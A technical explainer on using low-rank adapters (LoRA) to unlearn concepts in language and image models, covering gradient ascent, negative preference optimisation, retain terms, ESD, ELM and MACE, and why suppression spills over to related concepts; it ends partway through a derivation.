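# Unlearning with low-rank adapters and its spillover into other behaviour

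## Low-rank adapters, unlearning and what counts as spillover

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small set of extra weights added to a large neural network to change its behaviour while leaving its original weights unchanged. Most adapters add something, such as a writing style or skill at a particular task, but engineers can also train one to remove something, so that an image generator stops drawing a given object or a language model stops answering questions about a given pathogen. Researchers call this unlearning, and it tends to change other outputs as well. For example, *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) suggests that removing knowledge of virology from a language model may also make it worse on allergies. Such unintended changes are called spillover, and also ripple effects, collateral forgetting or concept bleeding.

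### What the adapter adds to the model

Most of the computation in a large model is multiplication by weight matrices. For each token (a word or piece of a word) or patch of an image, a layer receives a vector of numbers x, an activation, and multiplies it by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, changes every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and trained a correction beside it:

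$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. A turns the input x into r numbers, B turns those numbers into a vector as long as Wx, and the layer adds this correction to Wx. The correction is always a mixture of the same r directions, the columns of B, weighted by the r numbers from A. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune the training settings when the rank changes.

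A rank-r adapter for a d by k matrix has r(d + k) trained entries, while the full matrix has dk frozen ones. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in language models of about seven billion parameters, has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4096 entries each, or 65,536 in total, which is one trained number for every 256 frozen ones. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4 in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

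Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model computes exactly what the base model (the model without the adapter) computes. Every later difference between the two comes from the adapter's training. Researchers studying spillover can therefore run the same prompt with the adapter on and off, using the same random seed, and attribute any change in the output to the adapter.

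An engineer can merge the finished adapter into the model by computing W' once and storing it, so the model runs no slower than before. Subtracting the same product later gives W back. The correction can also be multiplied by a factor to make it stronger or weaker. Several adapters can go into one model. *UnGuide* (2025) describes a weighted sum of two unlearning adapters, one against dogs and one against the style of Vincent van Gogh. If the adapter is kept separate, an engineer can switch it off.

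### Unlearning, and why people want it

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE*, require three things of unlearning: the new model should behave as if it had never been trained on the material to be forgotten, it should perform as before on everything unrelated, and the process should take little computation. The exact standard for the first requirement is a model retrained from scratch without the material, but retraining a large language model is often infeasible. In practice, most researchers accept a change in output instead. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that, after unlearning, names Lyon as the capital of France. A model that had simply never been trained on the fact would not be expected to favour Lyon. The example therefore shows suppression, and leaves open whether the knowledge remains in the model.

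The forget set contains examples of the target concept, which the adapter is meant to suppress, and the retain set contains examples on which training tries to keep the model's behaviour unchanged. *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) defines both as parts of the original training data, which suits a request to delete particular records. For a concept such as an object or a field of knowledge, researchers usually assemble new sets. Some also specify a replacement for the model to produce where the target used to appear. Others leave out the retain set. Liu and colleagues train only on wrong or contradictory answers to the questions they want forgotten, so nothing in their training objective directly protects related facts.

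*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) lists several motives for unlearning: deletion requests under the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR), copyrighted text that models reproduce word for word, hazardous knowledge, and misinformation absorbed in training. With image generators, the usual targets are sexual imagery, the likenesses of real people and the styles of particular artists. Most of these problems come to light after the expensive training is over, and new ones keep appearing while the model is in use, so people look for a patch they can apply to a finished model.

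Adapters suit that purpose partly because training them takes few resources. Liu and colleagues estimate that their method needs about a tenth of the resources of full fine-tuning. The saving comes from storing far less optimiser data and using a small data set, but it is limited because every training step still passes through the whole frozen model. *Erase to Retain* (2025) reports unlearning ten to twenty times faster than retraining in networks that outline lesions and blood vessels in medical images, with under 3 per cent of the parameters trainable. An adapter's small size also does not seem to be much of a handicap, since forget sets are mostly small. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman (2025) compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning and found that they learned equally well from small and medium-sized data sets, falling behind only when the data exceeded what the adapter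 could hold. However, Schulman's experiments did not test unlearning.

Adapters are also attractive because they are reversible. If an adapter does harm, switching it off restores the original model, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues note that this simplifies debugging and later requests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a different kind of reversible adapter, which inserts a full trainable matrix after selected layers. The matrix starts as the identity, so it initially changes nothing, and removing it restores the original computation. Reversibility is a doubtful advantage for privacy, because the original weights, which still contain the personal data, remain on the operator's disk.

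The third attraction of adapters, that they act locally, is open to dispute. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, a survey of the method, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) count good retention of existing knowledge among its advantages because the pretrained weights stay as they were. Liu and colleagues argue more carefully that a training step on A and B behaves approximately like a full training step projected onto a low-dimensional set of directions, and that the directions left out "may encode unrelated capabilities". If so, those capabilities would survive. But even though W is frozen, the model's outputs come from W', which multiplies the activations of every prompt, so changing few weights can still change many answers. Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) object in *UnHype* that a merged adapter affects every pass through the model whatever the prompt, and that concepts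 close in meaning to the target can degrade with it.

One remedy is to decide for each prompt whether to use the adapter. *MLUBench* (2026) does this with a model that handles text and images, sending a prompt to an adapted copy only when it needs a particular adapter and to the unmodified base model otherwise.

### What to test: the case of the golf ball

Suppose someone trains an adapter to stop an image generator from drawing golf balls. The obvious test is to check that the prompt "a photo of a golf ball" no longer produces one. That test alone leaves most of the adapter's effects untested, so the evaluation needs four kinds of prompt.

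| Kind of prompt | Example | Wanted result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "a photo of a golf ball" | no golf ball | incomplete suppression |
| Paraphrase | "the small dimpled ball on a tee" | no golf ball | incomplete suppression |
| Neighbour | "a golf club", "a putting green", "a tennis ball" | as from the base model | spillover |
| Unrelated prompt | "a bowl of soup" | as from the base model | spillover |

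A neighbour is a concept close in meaning to the target that unlearning should leave intact. Spillover is any unintended change in the output on neighbours or unrelated prompts. Incomplete suppression is the opposite failure, in which the target still appears under some wordings or in some special cases. These terms also apply to language models. If the target is anthrax, the paraphrases ask about the same bacterium in other words, the neighbours are flu, vaccines and basic immunology, and an unrelated prompt could be about French grammar.

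Reducing one of these failures can worsen the other. An adapter that reacted only to the exact words "golf ball" would cause almost no spillover, but it would be useless because any rewording would get round it. To cover rewordings, it has to generalise beyond its forget set, and that generalisation can also affect what the model knows about golf clubs. A single model can show both failures. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on questions about biological weapons and on questions generated from related Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell on the neighbouring topics, yet it fell much less on reworded questions about the target topics than on the original test questions. An evaluator who looked only at the original questions would have overestimated how much knowledge had been removed.

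How far a neighbour lies from the target needs a measure, and Rinberg and colleagues supply one by treating spillover as a curve. Let c be the target, θ the base model, θ' the model after unlearning, and U a score such as the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Then

$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\,U(\theta,c') - U(\theta',c')\,\big]$$

is the average loss over all concepts c' at distance x from the target. A single retain score, usually from a general knowledge test, averages over this curve and can look healthy while the nearest concepts suffer badly.

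Every choice of the distance d has flaws. When Rinberg and colleagues ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to "Agent Orange", the herbicide, the seven nearest included those on an album of that name, the blood orange and the colour orange. Shared words also make concepts close in models. Wójcik and colleagues suppressed nudity in an image generator and then asked for a naked mole rat in its burrow, a nude-coloured lipstick and an illustration from an anatomy textbook. Some of the pictures shifted away from the base model's. A mole rat has little to do with nudity, so a thorough test needs prompts that share only a word with the target.

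It is not always clear which effects of unlearning are unintended. *MLUBench* takes the strict view that users state explicitly what they want removed, and that extending a request to unrelated concepts risks erasing valuable knowledge. That seems right for a golf ball. Hazardous knowledge is harder, because a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge, and Rinberg and colleagues accept that some loss around such a target is unavoidable. Someone suppressing knowledge of a weapon may also want the closest concepts removed, and would then count a drop in accuracy on those concepts as success.

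### Where the spillover might come from

Spillover could come from the low rank of the adapter, the training objective, or the way the base model stores concepts. The cause matters in practice because using a higher rank or a better objective is much easier than switching to a different base model.

Spillover may come from how the base model stores concepts, because related concepts share parts of the network. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons why suppressing dangerous biology or hacking damages related legitimate science. The two use the same vocabulary. Their activations are close together through the early and middle layers and separate mainly in the deeper ones. Single neurons also represent several concepts, because a network holds more features than it has dimensions. If shared storage is the main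 cause, the damage should be greatest where the base model's representations are most similar to those of the suppressed material, whatever form the update takes. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that pattern in a language model, where the retained examples whose activations were closest to the forget set changed most after unlearning.

The golf ball example shows that the training objective has some effect on spillover. Wójcik and colleagues trained their system once to replace the golf ball with "a sports ball" and once to replace it with whatever an empty prompt produces. They then prompted for related things that should have been unaffected and scored how well the images matched the prompts. The score was 0.254 with the sports ball and 0.236 with the empty prompt, under which golf clubs lost their metal heads and drifted towards generic landscape. The difference went in the same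 direction for all ten objects they tested this way, though for some it was slight. Their system generates a new adapter for each prompt, so the effect may differ in size for an ordinary fixed adapter. They also give no score for the unmodified model on these prompts, so it is unclear how much damage remained under the better replacement.

Low rank is the most contested of the suspected causes of spillover, because one can argue that it increases spillover or that it reduces it. A rank-8 adapter reduces each input to eight numbers, which it must use to tell a golf ball from a golf club. If those numbers do not separate the two, the adapter must treat them alike, and a higher rank should help. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues hold the opposite view, that the narrow bottleneck limits what the update can express and so keeps the model from drifting.

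*Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) compares unlearning with and without low-rank adapters in image recognition. Unlearning the class "tiger" cut accuracy on "lion", its nearest neighbour, by 75 per cent. The correlation between a class's similarity to the target and its loss of accuracy was 0.52 when only the output heads were trained, higher with small LoRA adapters, and 0.76 when the whole last layer of the shared network was trained. This fits the explanation that spillover comes from how the network stores related classes better than the explanation that it comes from low rank, since the least restricted update followed similarity most closely. But the correlation doesn't measure how much damage there was overall, and most of it came from the single nearest class.

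## How an adapter is trained to suppress a concept

Training an adapter means adjusting the numbers in A and B in small steps to lower a loss, which is a score for how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Unlearning data contain only an answer that should disappear, not the right answer as in ordinary training, so the engineer has to decide what should replace it. The main methods differ mostly in that decision. Several were first used to change all of a model's weights, but they work for adapters with the same loss, with only A and B changing. Below, θ is again the base model and θ' the model in training.

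### Gradient ascent

A language model assigns a probability P(y|x) to an answer y after a prompt x. Ordinary training raises that probability by minimising −log P(y|x). Gradient ascent flips the sign on the forget set, D_F:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\big[\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The idea is to remove knowledge by reversing the training that put it in. The loss to be minimised is then the log-probability of the answer, which has no minimum. An answer with a probability of one in a million has a log-probability of −13.8, and one with a probability of one in a trillion has −27.6. Nobody reading the outputs could tell these apart, but the second loss is twice as far below zero, and it can always go lower. Giving the adapter a low rank does not prevent this, because the entries of A and B can grow without limit.

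The weight updates do not shrink as the model unlearns, either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show this in *Negative Preference Optimization* for a simple classifier that multiplies an input x by a weight matrix and converts the results into probabilities. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, is (1 − p)x for the weights of the unwanted label, where p is the label's current probability. The gradient is close to zero while the model is confident of the label, but it approaches x as p falls and stays there, so training changes the weights most on examples that the model has already unlearned.

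Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent leads to what they call catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, in which a model first learns all the biographies and then has to forget some of them. When the task was to forget 1 per cent of the authors, the model's sixth training step brought it closest to a model that had never seen them, and then it got drastically worse. Models trained for longer produced gibberish. Training could be stopped early, but the right moment varied from case to case, and they found no pattern.

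### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. It compares the answer's probability with its probability in the base model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)}{P_{\theta}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

They started from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and dropped the preferred ones. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss above zero. To see its effect on training, write q for the ratio raised to the power β. Since log q = β(log P_θ' − log P_θ) and the base model is frozen, the gradient of q is βq times the gradient of log P_θ'. Then

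$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\nabla q}{1+q}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\frac{2q}{1+q}\,\nabla\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is the gradient used in gradient ascent, with each example weighted by 2q/(1 + q). At the start the two models agree, so q and the weight are both 1. The table gives later values for β = 0.1.

| Log of the probability ratio | Answer is now less likely by a factor of | q | Weight |
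|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 22,000 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| −50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 | 0.013 |

The push fades slowly. An answer that has become 22,000 times less likely, which is a log-ratio of about −10, still gets more than half the original push. Such a large drop can come from moderate changes to each token, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In a 20-token answer, a log-ratio of −10 means that each token keeps on average about 60 per cent of its former probability. With a larger β, the push fades sooner: at β = 0.5 the weight is already 0.013 at a log-ratio of −10. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

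*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten (2025)* credits the lower bound on the loss with making unlearning more stable. For logistic regression with nearly perpendicular forget examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. Because a logarithm still grows without limit, NPO slows the drift but does not stop it. In practice, the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so if the gradients from every example shrank at once, AdamW would partly undo the reduction. NPO's weighting of examples would then matter mainly for the balance between examples, and between the forget set and whatever else is in the loss.

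Bronec and Helcl (2025), in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, combined NPO with a low-rank adapter. NPO requires probabilities from both the base model and the model in training, which could normally mean keeping two models in memory. With an adapter, one model is enough, because switching the adapter off restores the base model.

### The retain term

Both losses above involve only the forget set. To protect everything else, researchers add a loss on the retain set, D_R. Bronec and Helcl used two such terms:

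$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{NPO} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big[-\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\big] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The γ term is ordinary training on the correct answers. The δ term penalises any departure from the base model's predictions, including its probabilities for wrong words, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the reported runs on OLMo-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the δ term alone did worse than the γ term alone, although in theory it is closer to the goal of keeping the model's behaviour as it was. The base model answered 51.0 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After 20 passes through the data, the figure was 37.0 per cent with the δ term alone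 and 44.9 per cent with either the γ term alone or both terms.

A retain term can even improve forgetting. Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 while removing 10 per cent of the TOFU authors, and the model came closer to one never trained on them. They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence structure while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as a model never trained on those facts would. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 made forgetting worse again. Gradient ascent still peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed, even with the retain term.

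The limits of this protection follow from the form of the loss. Whatever the details, the engineer minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_F}[\ell_{\text{forget}}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}[\ell_{\text{retain}}]$$

and both averages run over fixed collections of examples. Take two adapters that produce the same outputs on every example in both sets. They have exactly the same loss, even if one leaves pictures of golf clubs alone and the other ruins them. If golf clubs are in neither set, nothing in the objective favours the harmless adapter. Adding golf clubs to the retain set protects golf clubs, but then the same argument applies to putting greens. A small learning rate or an early stop limits how far the adapter moves overall, without distinguishing a golf club from a golf ball.

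Bronec and Helcl's results are consistent with this. Their retain set contained invented stories, invented biographies and documents from the model's original training corpus, but no exam questions as such. MMLU accuracy still fell by six points with both retain terms in the loss.

### Training towards a replacement

One can avoid the unbounded loss altogether by choosing a new answer ỹ for each forget prompt and training on it in the ordinary way:

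$$\mathcal{L}_{rep} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log P_{\theta'}(\tilde{y}\mid x)\big]$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model always gives the replacement, so training has a natural stopping point. But the model can also start giving the replacement in response to unrelated prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained to answer "I don't know" also tended to give that answer to common-sense questions. This isn't surprising, since a tendency to produce the phrase for any prompt would lower the loss almost as much as a selective one. Training on a different wrong answer for each question, such as Lyon as the capital of France in Liu and colleagues' example, avoids teaching the model a single phrase to repeat, but it teaches the model to assert falsehoods.

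In image generators, the replacement is another picture. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method by Kumari and colleagues that aligns the unwanted concept with a broader category, called an "anchor". For example, a prompt for one breed of dog might produce a generic dog. According to *All but One* (2023), this training also affects nearby concepts. A nearby anchor may still be better than an empty prompt, which did more damage in the golf ball experiment in the previous section.

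### Subtracting an adapter

An older approach, which Ilharco and colleagues described in 2023 as task arithmetic, has no unlearning loss at all. The engineer trains on the unwanted behaviour in the ordinary way, for example on a collection of toxic comments, and then subtracts the result:

$$W' = W - \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The adapter is trained in the ordinary way, so training cannot collapse as it can with gradient ascent. Subtracting the adapter is the doubtful step, because it only acts with a positive sign during training, and a deep network is not linear, so reversing the sign may not reverse the behaviour. The adapter may also learn the tone, length and language that the toxic comments share, in which case subtracting it pushes the model away from those too. There is no retain term to limit this unless the engineer adds further training.

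Some later image-editing methods use the adapter with both a positive and a negative sign. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train on pairs of images, such as a face with small eyes and a face with large ones. The adapter learns to fit one image when its sign is negative and the other when its sign is positive. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext (2026)* describes passes with the adapter at +s and −s, after which the sign of the adapter's weight controls whether the lights in a scene are on or off. Both adapters edit attributes, and neither result shows that subtracting an ordinary adapter removes a body of knowledge.

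### Guidance-based erasure in image models

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At step t the network receives the partly finished image x_t and the prompt c, and predicts the noise still in the image, ε(x_t, c, t). It can also make the prediction without a prompt, ε(x_t, t). The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution. Generators routinely use a technique called classifier-free guidance, which amplifies this difference to make the picture follow the prompt more closely.

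Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced, turns the contribution round. They begin with a distribution in which each image loses probability according to how strongly the base model associates it with the concept:

$$P_{\theta'}(x) \propto \frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Bayes' rule replaces P(c|x) with P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image then gives an expression in quantities that a diffusion model already estimates through its noise predictions. The target for training is

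$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \eta\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big]$$

In each training step, the model being trained partly denoises a random image with the prompt c. The frozen model then predicts the noise in that image twice, with and without the prompt. Combining these predictions as above gives a target, and the step adjusts the model being trained to reduce the squared distance between its own prediction and that target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, one image at a time. The method needs the name of the concept but no pictures. With η = 0, it would replace the concept with the output for an empty prompt, and a positive η pushes the output further from the concept. Unlike in gradient ascent, the frozen model fixes the target at each step, and the squared error cannot go below zero.

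The choice of layers also affects the scope of the erasure. When the target is an artist's name, Gandikota and colleagues recommend training only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the model. For nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, they train the other layers.

ESD has no retain term. *CRCE* (2025) calls this a key limitation because training accounts for neither related nor unrelated concepts. *All but One* reports that ESD tends to turn the target into something completely different and to disturb unrelated images. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still includes ESD among the baselines for a newer method.

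ESD changed the model's own weights, but low-rank versions soon followed, starting with LECO, a program by Tingrui Zhou. Zhou is also one of the people behind *Concept Sliders*, which trains an adapter towards a more general target:

$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c_t,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_t,t) + \eta\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_+,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_-,t)\big]$$

Here c_t is the subject of the picture, such as a person, c₊ is an attribute to strengthen, and c₋ is one to weaken. Erasure is the special case where c_t and c₋ are both the unwanted concept and c₊ is the empty prompt. Replacing η with 1 + η then gives exactly the ESD target. Multiplying the trained correction by a larger factor has much the same effect as retraining with a larger η.

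The adapters are small. *CASL* (2026) reproduces the method with rank-4 adapters, trained for 1,000 iterations, and leaves out the cross-attention layers. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layers.

*Concept Sliders* also has a partial substitute for a retain term. An adapter trained to make people look older sometimes changed their race or gender too. To prevent this, Gandikota and colleagues repeat the bracketed difference for each group on a list, with the group's name in both prompts, and add up the results. This reduced the share of images with a changed race or gender from 36 to 10 per cent. The sum cancels out unwanted differences among the listed groups, but it doesn't require unrelated images, such as a picture of a house, to stay the same.

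### A training run for text, from data to adapter

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), applies the same idea to language models. It uses the model's own predictions of what expert text looks like. In one run, it removes knowledge relevant to biological weapons from Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

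The forget set consists of 5,000 biology texts of at most 700 characters each. Two prefixes go with them: c₋ presents the text as the work of a bioweapons specialist, and c₊ as that of a novice who knows nothing about the subject. The frozen model reads each text without a prefix, with c₋ and with c₊. At every position, the three sets of predictions combine into a target for the next token:

$$P^{erased}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \propto P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P_\theta(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P_\theta(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

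The formula raises the probability of tokens that are more likely to come from a novice than from an expert, and lowers the probability of the rest. Gandikota and colleagues set the exponent, η, to 500, which is very large. Taken literally, the formula multiplies a token's probability by 0.007 if the token is 1 per cent less likely after the novice prefix than after the expert prefix, and by about 145 if it is 1 per cent more likely. Almost all the probability then goes to the few tokens with the highest novice-to-expert ratio, whether or not they suit the sentence. Gandikota and colleagues note that the model's text on erased subjects sometimes lacks coherence, and suspect that the modification is too aggressive in some cases.

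The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms, each a cross-entropy (CE), which is lowest when the trained model's distribution matches its target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{erase} = \mathbb{E}_{X\in D_F}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\theta'}(X),\,P^{erased}(X)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{X\in D_R}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\theta'}(X),\,P_{\theta}(X)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{fluency} = \mathbb{E}_{X_p\in D_F}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\theta'}(x_t\mid X_p,x_{1:t-1}),\,P^{erased}(x_t\mid X_p,x_{1:t-1})\big)$$

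The erase term trains the adapted model to match the target on the forget texts, and the retain term trains it to match the base model on the retain texts. The fluency term keeps its writing coherent when someone asks about the erased subject. For each forget prompt X_p, Gandikota and colleagues add a sentence that calls the subject harmful and proposes a more cheerful one, generate a continuation of T tokens from the modified distribution, and train the adapter on that continuation. Without this term, Zephyr-7B produced gibberish on such prompts. The two largest models they tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did not need it.

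The adapter has rank 4 and sits on layers 4 to 7 of the model, which gave the best balance between forgetting and general ability in a search. The best guide to choosing the loss weights is a sweep on a different model, Llama3-8B, which started with all three weights at 1 and varied one at a time. During training on Zephyr-7B, knowledge of the subject dropped suddenly about halfway through and then declined slowly. By the end, the model correctly answered 29.7 per cent of the test questions on hazardous biology, down from 64.4 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5 to 56.6 per cent, with slightly larger losses on some related subjects.

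Most of that selectivity came from the retain term. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the same adapter without it, MMLU accuracy fell to 23.6 per cent, no better than guessing. The adapter had rank 4 and was applied to only four layers, which suggests that low rank alone does not keep the damage local.

A fairly light retain term was enough to prevent this collapse. In the sweep on Llama3-8B, a weight of 0.5 raised MMLU accuracy from 24 to 61 per cent. Increasing the weight to 1 added only one more point, but raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 31 to 37 per cent. An engineer tuning the weight by MMLU alone would have little reason to go above 0.5, and would learn little about the nearest neighbours. It is also unclear how well the retain set covered those neighbours. Gandikota and colleagues say it is meant to protect "related but safe concepts", but in the same sentence describe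 its texts as unrelated to the erased concept.

### One adapter per concept: MACE

Someone running an image generator may want to remove a hundred people's likenesses at once. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate adapter for each concept and then combines them. It changes only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which process the prompt.

Lu and colleagues start with the words around the target, because the text encoder mixes information between words and the rest of a prompt can carry the concept by itself. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the marker at the end of the prompt, the model still generated a puppy. They adjust the matrices so that "photo" in "a photo of an airplane" produces the same key and value as "photo" in a prompt about the sky. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no step-by-step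 training. A preservation term holds the outputs steady for other words, which by default come from captions of everyday photographs.

The adapters then act on the target phrase itself. For each concept, the original model generates eight images, and a segmentation program marks the region M that shows the concept. Attention maps record how strongly each part of the image responds to each word. With A^i for the map of word i at layer l and step t, the loss is

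$$\min \sum_{i\in S}\sum_{l}\big\|A^{i}_{t,l}\odot M\big\|_F^2$$

where S contains the words of the target phrase. The loss is simply the sum of the squared attention values inside the region, so training pushes those values towards zero over 50 steps. It has no retain term. Lu and colleagues instead protect neighbours by concentrating on the later stages of denoising. In the early stages, a portrait of Bill Clinton is a vague face that could become any Bill, and changing those stages would also affect the others.

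The retain term comes back when they fuse the adapters. With Ŵ for the matrix after the first adjustment, B_iA_i for the adapter of concept i, F_i for the word vectors of that concept and R for the vectors to preserve, they solve

$$\min_{W^*}\sum_i\sum_{e\in F_i}\big\|W^*e-(\hat{W}+B_iA_i)e\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{e\in R}\big\|W^*e-We\big\|^2$$

The fused matrix should act on each target phrase as that phrase's own adapter would, and on everything in R as the original matrix did. Lu and colleagues compared this fusion with a plain weighted sum of the adapters, using a hundred celebrities to erase and a hundred to keep. A face recogniser identified 94 per cent of the kept celebrities in images from the original model, 32 per cent after the weighted sum, and 62 per cent after the fusion. It also identified 19 per cent of the erased celebrities after the fusion, compared with almost none after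 the weighted sum. Adding the emphasis on later denoising stages raised the figure for kept celebrities to 85 per cent and cut the figure for erased ones to 4 per cent.

The preservation term also protects some words outside R, because a matrix acts linearly. If W* gives the same output as W for two word vectors, it also does so for every weighted sum of them. The term does not protect a name whose vector is not a weighted sum of preserved vectors, and the effect on that name depends on the directions that the adapters changed.

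## Theory: why a low-rank update reaches other inputs

The effect of any low-rank adapter on an input depends on the directions that the adapter changed, as with the unprotected names in MACE. The size of the effect follows largely from the adapter's definition. Calculations below without a named source are elementary algebra, not published results.

### Overlap with the target

On any input x, the adapter changes the layer's output by

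$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

The correction BAx is zero only if B maps Ax to zero. If the r columns of B are linearly independent, this happens only when Ax is itself zero, which means x is orthogonal to every row of A. In a layer with 4096 input dimensions, a rank-8 adapter has no effect on a 4088-dimensional space of inputs. But an input with even a small component in the other eight dimensions gets some correction, and a loss computed only on the forget set does not penalize corrections to other inputs.

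In a rank-one adapter, A has a single row and B has a single column, b. If the row of A is the unit vector t in the direction of the target's activation, the adapter's correction for an input x is α(t·x)b. For inputs of length one, t·x is the cosine of the angle between x and the target. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.6 therefore gets 60 per cent of the target's correction, and an input with a cosine of 0.1 gets 10 per cent. Scaling the adapter down weakens all three corrections by the same factor, so it doesn't make the adapter more selective.

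The damage to the final output need not be in the same proportion, because the later layers are not linear. Suppose the right answer leads a single wrong one by 4 units of log-odds, which gives it a probability of 98 per cent, and the full correction removes 5 units. The target's right answer then falls to 27 per cent. If 60 per cent of the correction removes 60 per cent as much, or 3 units, the neighbour's right answer falls to 73 per cent. It is still the most likely answer, so a multiple-choice test would show no damage.

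A low-rank adapter can avoid this overlap. Let n be the neighbour's activation, also of length one. A rank-one adapter with the row (t − 0.6n)/0.64 would act on the target at full strength without affecting the neighbour, and the row would be only 1.25 times as long as t. A single row can leave any number of neighbours unaffected while still acting on the target, as long as the target's activation is not a weighted sum of theirs.

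Training on the target alone doesn't find that row. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for one training token with activation x. In full fine-tuning, the gradient for W is gxᵀ, which is itself a rank-one matrix. One step at learning rate η changes the output on another input x' by

$$-\eta\,g\,(x\cdot x')$$

The update's direction depends on x and not on x' because the loss contains no information about x'. Full fine-tuning therefore produces the same spillover as the rank-one adapter, and the amount depends on how much x' overlaps with x. Including a retain example adds a gradient term that can cancel the spillover onto that example and similar inputs.

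### The first training step

In the standard set-up that *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) describes, the random numbers in A are draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. B starts at zero, and the gradient for A contains B as a factor, as in the formula that Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, derive for their variant of the adapter. A therefore stays where it is in the first step, while B moves from zero to −η(α/r)g(Ax)ᵀ. The output on another input changes by

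$$-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 g\,\big[(Ax)\cdot(Ax')\big]$$

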